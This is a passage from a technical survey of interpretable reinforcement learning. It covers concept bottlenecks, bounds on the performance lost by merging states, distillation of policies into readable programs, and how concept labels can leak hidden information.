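A missing concept in a bottleneck is usually easier to notice than a false translation. If the bottleneck omits something the task requires, the agent will often earn less reward, which gives its designers a reason to look for the missing concept. They may get no warning if the omission matters only in rare situations or the reward doesn't cover it. A false translation, like a false commentary, leaves the agent's performance unchanged, and readers have less reason to doubt it when it is specific and well phrased. Somebody has to test the translation by other means, such as changing the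 internal pattern and checking whether behaviour changes as expected.

Today's text translations are therefore better for finding leads than for determining what an agent was doing. An investigator can follow up one surprising explanation with independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. A monitor that covers millions of actions can't do this for every explanation, and it will miss whatever the translation leaves out.

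In a small task such as DoorKey, people can list what matters and correct the values directly, so the risk of a false translation is hard to justify. Translation, despite its errors, is worth pursuing for general-purpose language models because nobody can write such a list for them. Sreedharan and Kambhampati's approach is a useful compromise when users can name some of the relevant concepts, because it leaves the agent's representation unchanged and can detect when the users' words are not enough.

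## How much performance readable states cost

Many engineers let an agent use its own representation because they expect a readable one to make it perform worse. Performance may drop because the state description lumps together situations that call for different actions, or because the decision rule is too simple to make good use of an adequate description. Theoretical results bound the loss from lumping states together, while nearly everything known about simple decision rules comes from experiments.

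### A limit on the loss from merging states

A list of concepts is a state abstraction, because a policy that acts on concepts can't tell apart two states with the same concept values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved how much value such a policy can lose. Suppose that whenever two states share a description, their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. One can then build a smaller decision problem whose states are the descriptions, find its best policy $\pi_\phi$, and use that policy in the original task. In every state $s$,

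$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In the smaller problem, each description's rewards and transitions are weighted averages of those of the states it covers. Averaging at this step can therefore make an action's value wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, averaging at the next step can add another $\gamma\varepsilon$, and so on, for a total error of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At worst, the agent overestimates the action it picks by this amount and underestimates the best action by the same amount, so a single choice can lose $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. The agent makes such a choice at every step, so the discounted losses add up to at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

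Raman and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a loop, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. Any action in state 1 or 3 earns a reward of 1, and any action in state 2 or 4 earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent should stay in odd states, which are each worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and leave even states, which are each worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

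Suppose the policy may use only one yes-or-no concept. The concept "the number is even" lets it act optimally. The concept "the number is divisible by three" separates state 3 from the other three states, which must then share an action. If that action were "stay", an agent in state 2 or 4 would never earn a reward. The best shared action is to move in one direction, here to the right, until the agent reaches state 3.

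| State | Value with "even" (optimal) | Value with "divisible by three" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 | 0.43 |

For "even", states with the same description have identical action values, so $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the bound correctly guarantees no loss. For "divisible by three", staying is worth 10 in state 1 but only $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ in state 2, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.9. The bound is then $2 \times 1.9 / 0.01 = 380$, although the largest actual loss is 0.9 and no state in this task is worth more than 10.

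Abel and colleagues point out that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the highest value any state could have. With rewards between 0 and 1, that value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$. This limit is 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Few lists of concepts chosen by people will meet this condition in a sizable task.

A designer can therefore use the bound to confirm that a very good vocabulary is safe, but not to show that a vocabulary is bad. Upworld, one of Abel and colleagues' test tasks, illustrates both points. The agent moves left, right or up in a grid and earns reward only at the top. All squares in a row have the same action values, so the row number alone is a perfect description, however wide the grid is. But moving up is the best action everywhere, so the agent could still act optimally with a description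 that treated the whole grid as one state. That description's $\varepsilon$ would be large because the rows differ in value, and the bound depends on these differences even when they don't affect which action is best.

Calculating $\varepsilon$ also requires the optimal action values, which means solving the task first, so the bound is more useful for explaining where losses come from than for predicting them.

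How the loss grows depends on the task. Abel and colleagues merged states more and more aggressively, with $\gamma = 0.95$. In a random task with 100 states, performance declined smoothly, because many policies were nearly optimal and some of them remained available after each merger. In a taxi task, the agent lost nothing up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.02, where the bound would have allowed a loss of 16 out of a possible 20, but performance collapsed at slightly larger values. They attribute the collapse to the task's single goal, since the agent earns nothing once the description omits something it needs to deliver its passenger. Likewise, a DoorKey agent that couldn't tell whether it had the key might never reach the goal.

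### When the future depends on history

Merging states can also break the Markov assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next. Suppose the agent in the loop sees only "not divisible by three" and is equally likely to be in state 1, 2 or 4. If it moves right, it reaches state 3 with probability 1/3. If it doesn't get there, it started in state 1 or 4 and is now in state 2 or 1, so the next move succeeds with probability 1/2. If that fails too, the third move is certain to succeed. The description and the action are the same each time, but the probability of reaching state 3 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 to 1.

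The smaller decision problem leaves this out because it gives each hidden state a fixed weight. With equal weights, the probability is always 1/3 and the merged state's value is 8.33, while the true average for the three states is 8.76. The bound already allows for this error. A person who learned from past logs how often "move right" reaches state 3 would make the same mistake, however clear the description was.

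Memory can recover some of the loss. Suppose the agent moves right once and still sees "not divisible by three". If the move earned a reward, the agent started in state 1 and is now in state 2, so it should move on. If the move earned nothing, it started in state 4 and is now in state 1, where it should stay. Using this memory raises the average value from 9.07 to 9.28, about halfway to the optimum. Wen and colleagues' kitchen robot used the previous step's concepts in a similar way. But a person can then no longer predict the action from the current state alone.

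### Choosing concepts by the decisions they affect

Since a concept is useful when it separates states that need different treatment, a computer can search a long list of candidates for the most useful ones. Raman and colleagues do this by measuring how different two states are with

$$D(s, s') = \max_a \left| Q^{*}(s, a) - Q^{*}(s', a) \right|$$

Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, adds up $D$ over all pairs of states that would share a description and picks the $k$ concepts that minimize this sum. In the loop, "even" gives a sum of 0 and "divisible by three" gives 3.8, so it picks "even". The chosen concepts must also give different descriptions to the two states in at least 75% of the pairs whose best actions differ, or slightly fewer if no set of $k$ concepts can do so.

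The action values come from an ordinary unreadable agent, which the designer must train first. The algorithm records the states this agent visits, and a standard optimisation program searches for the best set. Raman and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The search took under ten minutes in their tests because agents visit few of the possible combinations. In Pong, the 228 candidates produced only 1,951 distinct descriptions in 200,000 steps.

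They also prove that one version of the algorithm, which must separate pairs strictly in order of how different they are, finds the set with the smallest possible $\varepsilon$. That version did worse on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, so the main experiments dropped the strict ordering. Their good results therefore come from a version without this guarantee.

In the tests, each policy received a quarter of the candidate concepts, such as three of 12 in CartPole and 11 of 44 in a MiniGrid task with a key and a door. The alternative methods chose concepts at random, chose those whose values varied most, or greedily chose those that best accounted for differences in action values. When the policies received true concept values, the new algorithm beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 28% in MiniGrid, 5% in Boxing and 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing. These gains are relative,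 so a large one may partly reflect how badly the alternatives did. In MiniGrid, the new algorithm chose three of the four concepts about which way the agent faces, which an agent needs to know to turn correctly, while the variance and greedy methods chose none.

The algorithm did poorly in Pong with true concept values but very well when a neural network predicted them. Raman and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's concepts make better use of uncertainty. Another possibility is that the policy received the network's unrounded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. A score can show how far the ball is from a threshold as well as which side it is on, so the predicted values may have contained more information than the true ones.

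A good selection also needs enough concepts and accurate predictors. With only two concepts, the CartPole policy could score no more than 38 out of 100, which is lower than the limit with 85% accurate predictors. In MiniGrid, more accurate predictors mainly made training faster, while more concepts raised the final score. The algorithm doesn't choose the number of concepts, $k$, so designers still have to decide how many more concepts people should have to read for a higher score.

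Scores for concept-based agents can hide this loss in performance. LICORICE, for example, scored high relative to an agent that received the true values of the same concepts, so its scores don't measure how much performance either agent lost by having only those concepts.

### Forty thousand policies written as plain programs

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) examines how much performance agents lose when they use simpler decision rules. The experiments covered 16 tasks: eight classic control problems such as CartPole, four simulated robots, and four Atari games described by object positions. For each task, Kohler and colleagues used the distillation methods behind VIPER to train simpler policies to copy an already trained neural network from a public collection.

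The simpler policies were ordinary decision trees; oblique trees, whose nodes compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold; linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of the inputs; and very small neural networks. Repeated runs with various sizes and settings produced about 40,000 policies, of which roughly 35,000 were for classic control, 5,000 for robots and only 400 for Atari.

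To compare such different policies, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each one as a plain Python program with every calculation written out. For Mountain Car, with position $x$ and velocity $v$, a linear policy becomes

$$\begin{aligned} \text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575 \\ \text{do nothing:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63 \\ \text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 \end{aligned}$$

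and the car takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.3 and velocity 0.04, the scores are −0.95, 0.34 and 0.61, so it pushes right. This rewriting matters because a software library can run a large network almost as quickly as a small one, which hides the difference in complexity. Before the rewriting, policies of the same kind but very different sizes got nearly the same measurements.

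The two proxies for simulatability are the time a program takes to choose an action, which represents the work of tracing one decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes, which represents the work of reading the whole policy. They can rank policies differently because each decision in a tree uses only one path from top to bottom. Trees were easier to follow than neural networks when measured by running time, but a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

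No kind of policy was best on every task. Small neural networks matched the experts most often in classic control, and trees did so most often in Atari. In LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small network had the best combination of simplicity and reward. This fits Marton and colleagues' finding that a small tree did far worse than a network at the same kind of task.

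In Pong, a tree offered the best combination of performance and readability, and only policies that were simple enough solved the game. Kohler and colleagues' explanation is that simplicity can stop a policy from fitting accidental details of its training data. The larger policies may also have needed more data or better settings, since all of them were fitted with a software library's standard methods.

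The study's clearest failure was in Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers and the agent has 18 actions. None of the simpler policies solved the game, including the small neural networks, so the failure wasn't limited to readable policies. Delfosse and colleagues' guided SCoBots scored 2,411 in Seaquest, above the 2,000 points that Kohler and colleagues required, although the two studies may have used different game settings. Those agents chose their actions using a shorter list of objects and relations that people had edited. The difficulty may therefore be in using a small program to copy a policy that takes 180 raw numbers as input, rather than in the game itself.

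Kohler and colleagues then examined which properties of a task predict how simple its good policies are. The number of state dimensions was the most important, with 81% of the total importance for running time and 36% for size. This is partly a result of how they wrote the programs. A linear policy needs six multiplications per decision in Mountain Car and 3,240 in Seaquest, regardless of how hard the games are.

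### What running time and file size leave out

Kohler and colleagues did not have people read these programs. They support their measurements mainly by showing that the results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models based on equations. They also found that small neural networks that scored better on these measurements took less time to verify formally. This is reasonable evidence that the measurements track how much computation a policy does, but a policy can be hard to understand for other reasons.

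A computer multiplies 22.592 by 0.04 about as fast as it checks whether one number is larger than another, but most people find the comparison much easier. Replacing `s[4]` with `ball_height` throughout a program would make the program easier to read but larger in bytes, so a measure based on size would rate it as harder to read. Similarly, a person can understand "for each enemy, check whether it is close" as one idea, but writing out the loop repeats the calculation for each enemy. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that their size measurement would change during an episode if a policy contained loops like this.

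Running times are also misleading unless both policies are implemented in the same way. In *Code to Control*, a program written by a language model chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 for a neural network trained with PPO. The two ran on different software, so the difference in speed doesn't measure how much easier the program is to understand.

Other researchers count features of the policy's structure. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* reports lines of code, the number of independent paths through a program, and how deeply its conditions are nested. As a language model improved its program for Pong, the program grew from 49 lines and 2 paths to 131 lines and 16 paths, which gave a reader much more to follow. The final version won with a perfect score of 21. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) uses programs to schedule work. Deeper programs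 can represent stronger policies, but the researchers stopped at a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures a tree's simplicity by its number of leaves. It prunes a distilled tree one step at a time and records the reward after each cut. This is more useful to a designer than a single score because it shows how each cut affects the reward and where the reward starts to fall. Finding out whether people understand the smaller tree better would still require testing them.

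### Why mazes can be free

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that a shallow decision tree can be an optimal policy for one family of tasks. The agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible without running into $k$ box-shaped obstacles. In $d$ dimensions, the tree's depth grows no faster than $\log k + 2^d$.

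The proof for a flat maze starts by extending every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze and drawing two more lines through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangles, and the agent can move freely within any rectangle that isn't part of an obstacle. Mansour and colleagues show that some shortest route always leaves a rectangle at one of its corners. The tree therefore only has to find the agent's rectangle and, for each of its four corners, add the agent's distance to the corner and the known distance from there to the goal. The agent then heads for the corner with the smallest total.

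With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Finding the right column takes about eight comparisons, because each one halves the number of columns left. Finding the row takes another eight, and choosing between four corners takes three. A person could trace such a decision, but nobody could read the whole tree, because it needs branches for about 40,000 rectangles. Kohler and colleagues raise a related objection, asking how Mansour and colleagues can be sure that trees like these are interpretable.

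The result also depends on mazes being orderly. The designer knows where every obstacle is, nothing else moves, and each action has a predictable result, except that the proof allows a fixed probability that a move fails and the agent stays where it is. The number of dimensions matters even more. A box has four corners in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten, and about $10^{54}$ in 180. Seaquest isn't a maze, but this growth shows why a proof for two or three dimensions gives little assurance about a game with 180. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of chance and other tasks as open problems.

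### Which conditions decide

Experiments on small tasks agree with the maze result. *BASIL* (2025) evolved short symbolic rules that matched or beat deep Q-networks, a standard kind of neural agent, on CartPole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, where the state consists of two to six numbers.

A distilled tree can outperform the network it copies. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports this for some versions of two Atari games. One tree for Road Runner beat its network although its fidelity, a measure of how well it reproduced the network's policy, was only 54.7%. A simpler model for Ms. Pac-Man performed badly despite a fidelity of 82.9%. A model that copies most of its network's choices can still perform badly if its few mistakes are serious. A tree that scores well but often disagrees with its network is a new policy, so people shouldn't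 use it to explain what the network does.

For harder tasks, the results depend on how thoroughly someone has searched for a readable policy. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, wrote and revised Python programs to play eight Atari games. The programs and two kinds of neural network received the same information about objects, which makes the comparison fairer than if the networks had received pixels. On a scale where random play scores 0 and human play 100, the median score was 44 for the programs, 72 for deep Q-networks and 108 for PPO. The programs reached their best scores in a median of about eight minutes, while the networks took more than three and a half hours.

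The programs in *Code to Control* did better against PPO. In Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, they beat a PPO agent trained for 20 million steps, but they lost to it in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. These scores come from the best single episode of each run, so they overstate how well the programs usually play. One large improvement came from a change that is very easy to read. A Pong program moved its paddle to the ball's current height. The language model changed it to aim for where the ball would be five time steps later and to allow a smaller error, and the score rose from −8 to 18.

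The same method gave mixed results for simulated robots, where a language model proposed readable features and a search algorithm fitted their weights. A two-legged "half-cheetah" ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps, but a walking robot covered about three metres and a humanoid ended up slightly behind where it started. The walker's poor result may be due to its reward rather than to readable features. It is rewarded at every step just for staying upright, while the half-cheetah is rewarded only for moving forward, so the search may have found weights that keep the walker almost still. The number of dimensions can't fully explain the difference between these two robots, since both have 17.

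Failing to find a good readable policy doesn't prove that none exists, as Mansour and colleagues note about games like Go. The latest language models have already found better readable policies, as Zhang and colleagues show with programs written by GPT-6 Astra, though mainly for tasks whose source code an agent can read.

Readable states should reduce performance little or not at all when a short description separates the situations that need different actions and the agent can obtain the values in that description accurately. The number of raw inputs matters less than whether people can replace them with a few objects and relations. Small omissions do limited harm when the task also has many good solutions. But an agent can fail completely if the description leaves out a particular fact that success depends on, so designers should test for missing concepts before they simplify anything else.

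The loss in performance also depends on how much of the agent has to be readable. In Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues kept their rules short by leaving the steering to neural networks. Making the steering readable too would probably reduce performance far more, and would help only people who need to understand the agent at that level.

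## Whether the labels mean what they say

An agent whose list of concepts omits something important sometimes performs almost as well as one with a full list, because the predicted values of its concepts also carry the missing information, which is called leakage. A person reading the state sees a correct value for one property but can't tell that the policy also uses that value to infer another.

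### How a door label can give away the key

In a hypothetical variant of DoorKey, the door starts open, and the agent must find the key and carry it to the goal. The designers left the key's position out of the list of concepts. The concept predictor outputs a probability that the door is open, which happens to be 0.93 when the key is to the agent's left and 0.97 when it is to the right. The policy learns to turn left when the value is below 0.95 and right when it is above. A supervisor who sees either number correctly concludes that the door is open.

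The concept loss does almost nothing to prevent this. It is 0.0726 for a probability of 0.93 and 0.0305 for 0.97. If the two cases are equally common, the average loss is 0.0515, compared with 0.0513 for a predictor that outputs 0.95 in both. Encoding the key's side therefore raises the average loss by only about 0.0002, and almost any gain in reward outweighs that.

Correcting the value makes the agent perform worse. If the supervisor sets the value to 1 to confirm that the door is open, the policy turns right regardless of where the key is.

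Rounding to 0 or 1 removes the difference, since both values become 1. The policy can no longer locate the key, so it has to guess and turns the wrong way half the time. Rounding also discards information that the label does describe. A probability of 0.55 means the label about the door is only slightly more likely to be true than false, so an agent might sensibly move closer to check, but after rounding it acts as it would at 0.99.

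*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) notes from earlier work that even rounded values can leak, though less. For example, the predictor might output "shut" whenever the key is on the left. This value would be false but useful to the policy. Checking concept accuracy could catch it. The risk is greatest when reward can influence the predictor. Ye and colleagues prevent that influence by freezing the predictor while the policy learns, but a policy that receives unrounded probabilities could still exploit accidental differences in them.

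### Measuring leakage

Researchers define leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A; B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. If the key is equally likely to be on either side, its side has an entropy of 1 bit. The true concept, "the door is open", is the same in both cases, so it provides 0 bits about the key's side, while the predicted probability provides the full 1 bit.

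Let $C_i$ be a true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ its predicted value and $Y$ the correct output, which for an agent would be the best action. There are two forms of leakage:

$$\text{interconcept: } I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \qquad\qquad \text{task: } I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

The invented example is task leakage, because the door's value reveals which way to turn. If "key on the left" were also on the list, the example would be interconcept leakage too. The comparison with the true concept matters because concepts are often related. In ordinary DoorKey, an open door is good evidence that the agent has picked up the key, so a predicted door value that conveys no more than that about the key doesn't leak.

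Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn the two inequalities into scores between 0 and 1. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and the interconcept leakage score (ICL) are

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad N(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\, H(b)}}$$

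Averaging over all concepts, or over pairs of concepts, gives a score for the whole model. In the invented example, the correct turn has an entropy of 1 bit, so the door's CTL is $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$, the highest possible value.

Such scores are necessary because a model can have perfect accuracy despite leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classified computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model's task accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model was trained with a concept weight, $\lambda$, one tenth as large.

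Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this kind of drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. ICL's was usually weaker. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't reliably predict the result of a particular correction.

Parisini and colleagues also tested what causes leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it in models that passed on probabilities. Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the final decision rule was too simple for the task, so designers who keep the rule short to make it readable risk more leakage. If the concept predictor is still being trained, it can compensate for the simple rule, for instance by making the value for "door open" depend on whether the agent has the key. Distilling a tree over a fixed predictor doesn't cause this, because the predictor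 can't adjust to the tree.

A low score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scores almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image, bypassing the concepts. CTL also examines concepts one at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of values reveals. Makonnen and colleagues instead estimate $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information that all the predicted concepts together provide about the answer once the true ones are known. They tested this measure mainly on synthetic data, where the estimates were sometimes negative, although the true value can't be.

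### Predicting a concept does not exclude everything else

According to Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the standard training method makes leakage possible. The concept loss requires concept $c_j$ to be recoverable from its representation $z_j$, the number or numbers the network assigns to it. This ensures that $z_j$ contains everything about $c_j$, but doesn't stop it from containing other information. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept loss.

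Their remedy adds a second prediction, from the concept back to its representation. The target is 3 if a yes-or-no concept is true and −3 if it is false, and a penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. If $z$ in the invented case is the logarithm of the odds that the door is open, the probabilities 0.93 and 0.97 correspond to values of 2.59 and 3.48, with squared distances of 0.17 and 0.23. A representation that ignored the key could be 3 in both cases and have no penalty. The difference that added 0.0002 to the ordinary loss now adds about 0.2, before the penalty is multiplied by the designer's weight.

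Almudévar and colleagues took five image collections, left some task-relevant properties out of the concepts, and measured how much the representations revealed about the omitted properties. The table compares a standard bottleneck with the strictest version of their own bottleneck.

| Image collection | Omitted information, standard | Omitted information, strict | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, strict |
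|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In MPI3D, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that described other properties, such as its colour. The standard model named the shape almost perfectly, although correct values for those concepts reveal little about shape. Nearly all of its success must therefore have come from leakage. The strict version scored 24.9%, which is much closer to what is possible from the concepts alone.

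Leakage also keeps the standard model's accuracy high when a concept is missing from the list, so there is no drop in performance, which would normally reveal the omission. The strict method works less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it hardly reduced the information about omitted concepts, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely remains difficult for varied images.

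### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Outside the laboratory, lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every property a task will need. A model restricted to such a list can't use anything else in the image, so people who need accurate answers will probably choose an unreadable network instead. It would be better to let the missing information through while keeping the named concepts correctable.

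On this account, leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency: the representation keeps whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the named concepts. The second is localisation: the information about each concept stays in the part that changes when a person corrects that concept. In the invented example, a separate, unnamed number would store which side the key is on, instead of the door's value. Setting the door to 1 would then leave that information intact.

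To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the errors a model makes when it receives the true value of every named concept:

$$L_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, L_y\big( f(g(x \mid C := c)),\ y \big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $L_y$ is the ordinary task loss, and $C := c$ means that the true values replace the predicted ones. If the door's value also encoded the key's side, the replacement would erase that information and raise this loss. Training therefore favours storing the information where corrections can't overwrite it.

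The main evidence comes from a test on photographs of 200 bird species, using 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model trained with the new loss, with 500 unnamed numbers beside its concepts, identified 73.3% of the birds, while a model designed not to leak identified 47.6%. The first model predicted the concepts about as well as the non-leaky one, and correcting its concepts made it more accurate. The two models also used the concepts in much the same way. Of the five inputs that mattered most for each species, they shared an average of 4.31, compared with 4.45 for two separately trained non-leaky models. Without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.01.

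These results show that leakage doesn't always prevent useful corrections. They are weaker evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when its concept list is incomplete. In a similar 22-concept test, Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% accuracy with a classifier given the true concept values. Much of the non-leaky model's poor result may therefore come from mistakes in predicting its concepts, which better perception could fix without any leakage.

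Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful and that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. Such a model can't fully explain why an answer is correct, but a strict bottleneck does show everything the model's own decision depended on. With benign leakage, a supervisor sees only some of the reasons for a decision, and the missing ones may have determined it.

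### Partial corrections and changed conditions

The new loss trains a model for the case where somebody has corrected every concept, but a supervisor will normally correct only one or two. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes, and still do much worse after a correction. The two conditions describe what the representation contains, not how the rest of the model responds when part of that representation changes.

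Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. After training with $L_{\mathrm{int}}$, correcting every concept helped on average, but 91.2% of the orders at some stage raised the model's loss above its level before any correction. They then added a penalty for every training example in which correcting one more concept increased the loss. With the penalty, 51.4% of the orders still raised the loss above that starting level at some stage, but the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

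A worse result after a partial correction isn't proof of leakage. One other explanation is that a single correction creates a combination the model has never seen. In ordinary DoorKey, changing "door open" to yes while the key is still in its original place creates a situation that hardly ever occurs in play, and the policy may respond badly to it even if no value leaks.

The most serious objection is that leaked information depends on patterns that held in training but may fail when conditions change, and nobody checks those patterns because they have no label. Suppose somebody repaints the invented door and the predictor becomes more confident, so that it outputs 0.97 or more regardless of where the key is. Every reading of the door is still correct and concept accuracy is perfect, but the agent now always turns right. With benign leakage, correcting the door reading would not affect the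 information about the key's side, but a change in lighting or layout could still corrupt that information by altering the unnamed number itself.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make corrections fail when conditions change and may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but sets these concerns aside because they affect neural networks in general. It is fair not to blame concept models for a problem they share with other networks, but people often choose concept models to avoid it. In Zabounidis and colleagues' robot experiments, correcting the concepts after the move from simulation rescued only the team without a residual channel. Those experiments didn't use the new loss, $L_{\mathrm{int}}$, so they don't test it. Repeating them with that loss would be valuable.

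### What changes when the model is a policy

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification, where a model makes one decision per picture. There is much less research on leakage in policies. Balloch, whose agents have a bottleneck in their world model, leaves open whether changing the form of the bottleneck would cause leakage.

Unlike a classifier's errors, a policy's errors can accumulate. If leaked information causes a wrong decision in one state out of a hundred, a classifier is still 99% accurate, but an agent that makes a hundred such decisions has only a 37% chance of getting them all right. Each wrong action can also take the agent to states it rarely saw in training, where the leaked pattern may no longer hold. In many tasks the agent can recover from a wrong turn, but it can't recover from some mistakes, such as stepping into lava.

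Leakage is also harder to measure in agents. A classifier's images come with correct answers, which serve as $Y$ in the leakage scores. For an agent, somebody first has to work out the best action in each state, and the set of states changes as the policy improves.

Memory can also let information influence an agent's actions without passing through the concepts. If an agent stores information from its raw observations and later uses it to choose an action, the current concept values show only part of what it acted on. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that simple classifiers could use the memory of an agent in a box-pushing game to predict which squares it would later step onto and in which directions it would push boxes. That agent had no bottleneck, but its memory held plans that a list of facts about the present wouldn't have revealed.

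Storing only past concept values restricts this route but doesn't close it. A single value rounded to 0 or 1 and recorded over ten steps can distinguish $2^{10}$, or 1,024, histories. The memory in Wen and colleagues' kitchen robot is safer because it consists of the previous step's named concepts, all of which a person can read.

There is only weak evidence of leakage in policies. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best that a model could achieve with the true concepts. Raman and colleagues' Pong policy did much better with predicted concepts than with true ones, which may be due to leakage through the unrounded scores it received. But the policy given the true values may just have learned badly.

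Other agents learn their concepts without labels, and researchers name them afterwards. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) does this for teams in the strategy game StarCraft. Its method measures how strongly each learned concept affects the network's reconstruction of each kind of observation, such as the state of a particular enemy. It then matches each kind of observation to a different concept in the way that maximizes the total strength. In one battle, the concept matched to one enemy became much more active just as the team began a counter-attack. The name is plausible, but the method would have given a single name even to a concept that encoded several things, and the timing doesn't show that the concept caused the attack.

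### Prism: concepts that cause actions

Interventions can show that a policy uses a value. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) applies them to agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. It first trains an ordinary agent and freezes the part of its network that processes the board. A standard clustering method then sorts the agent's internal representations of many positions into 64 groups, which Pravetz calls concepts. A new policy learns to choose moves from only the number of the position's group. The version based on the strongest agent won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, a conventional Go program, about the same share as the original agent.

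To test whether the groups affect the choice of move, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each one's group with five alternatives in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 interventions. Pravetz then disabled one group at a time by making the agent play random legal moves in that group's positions. Disabling group C16, which covered 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Disabling the most common group, C47, which covered 33.0%, cut it only to 90.6%, so how often a group appears is a poor guide to how much it matters.

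These results show that the groups drive the agent's actions. They can't show that a name for a group is right, because the groups have only numbers. Suppose a person looked through the positions in C16 and named it "stones under attack". If they had named it "stones safe" instead, the interventions would still change the same moves, and disabling the group would still lose the same games. The second test measures how much it matters to play well in those positions, whatever they have in common.

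Any name for a group would also apply only to one run of the clustering. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with different random starting points, the groups agreed only partly, scoring 0.214 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The win rate doesn't show that the groups capture good strategy either, because a policy that gave the same response to every position beat GnuGo in 97.2% of games.

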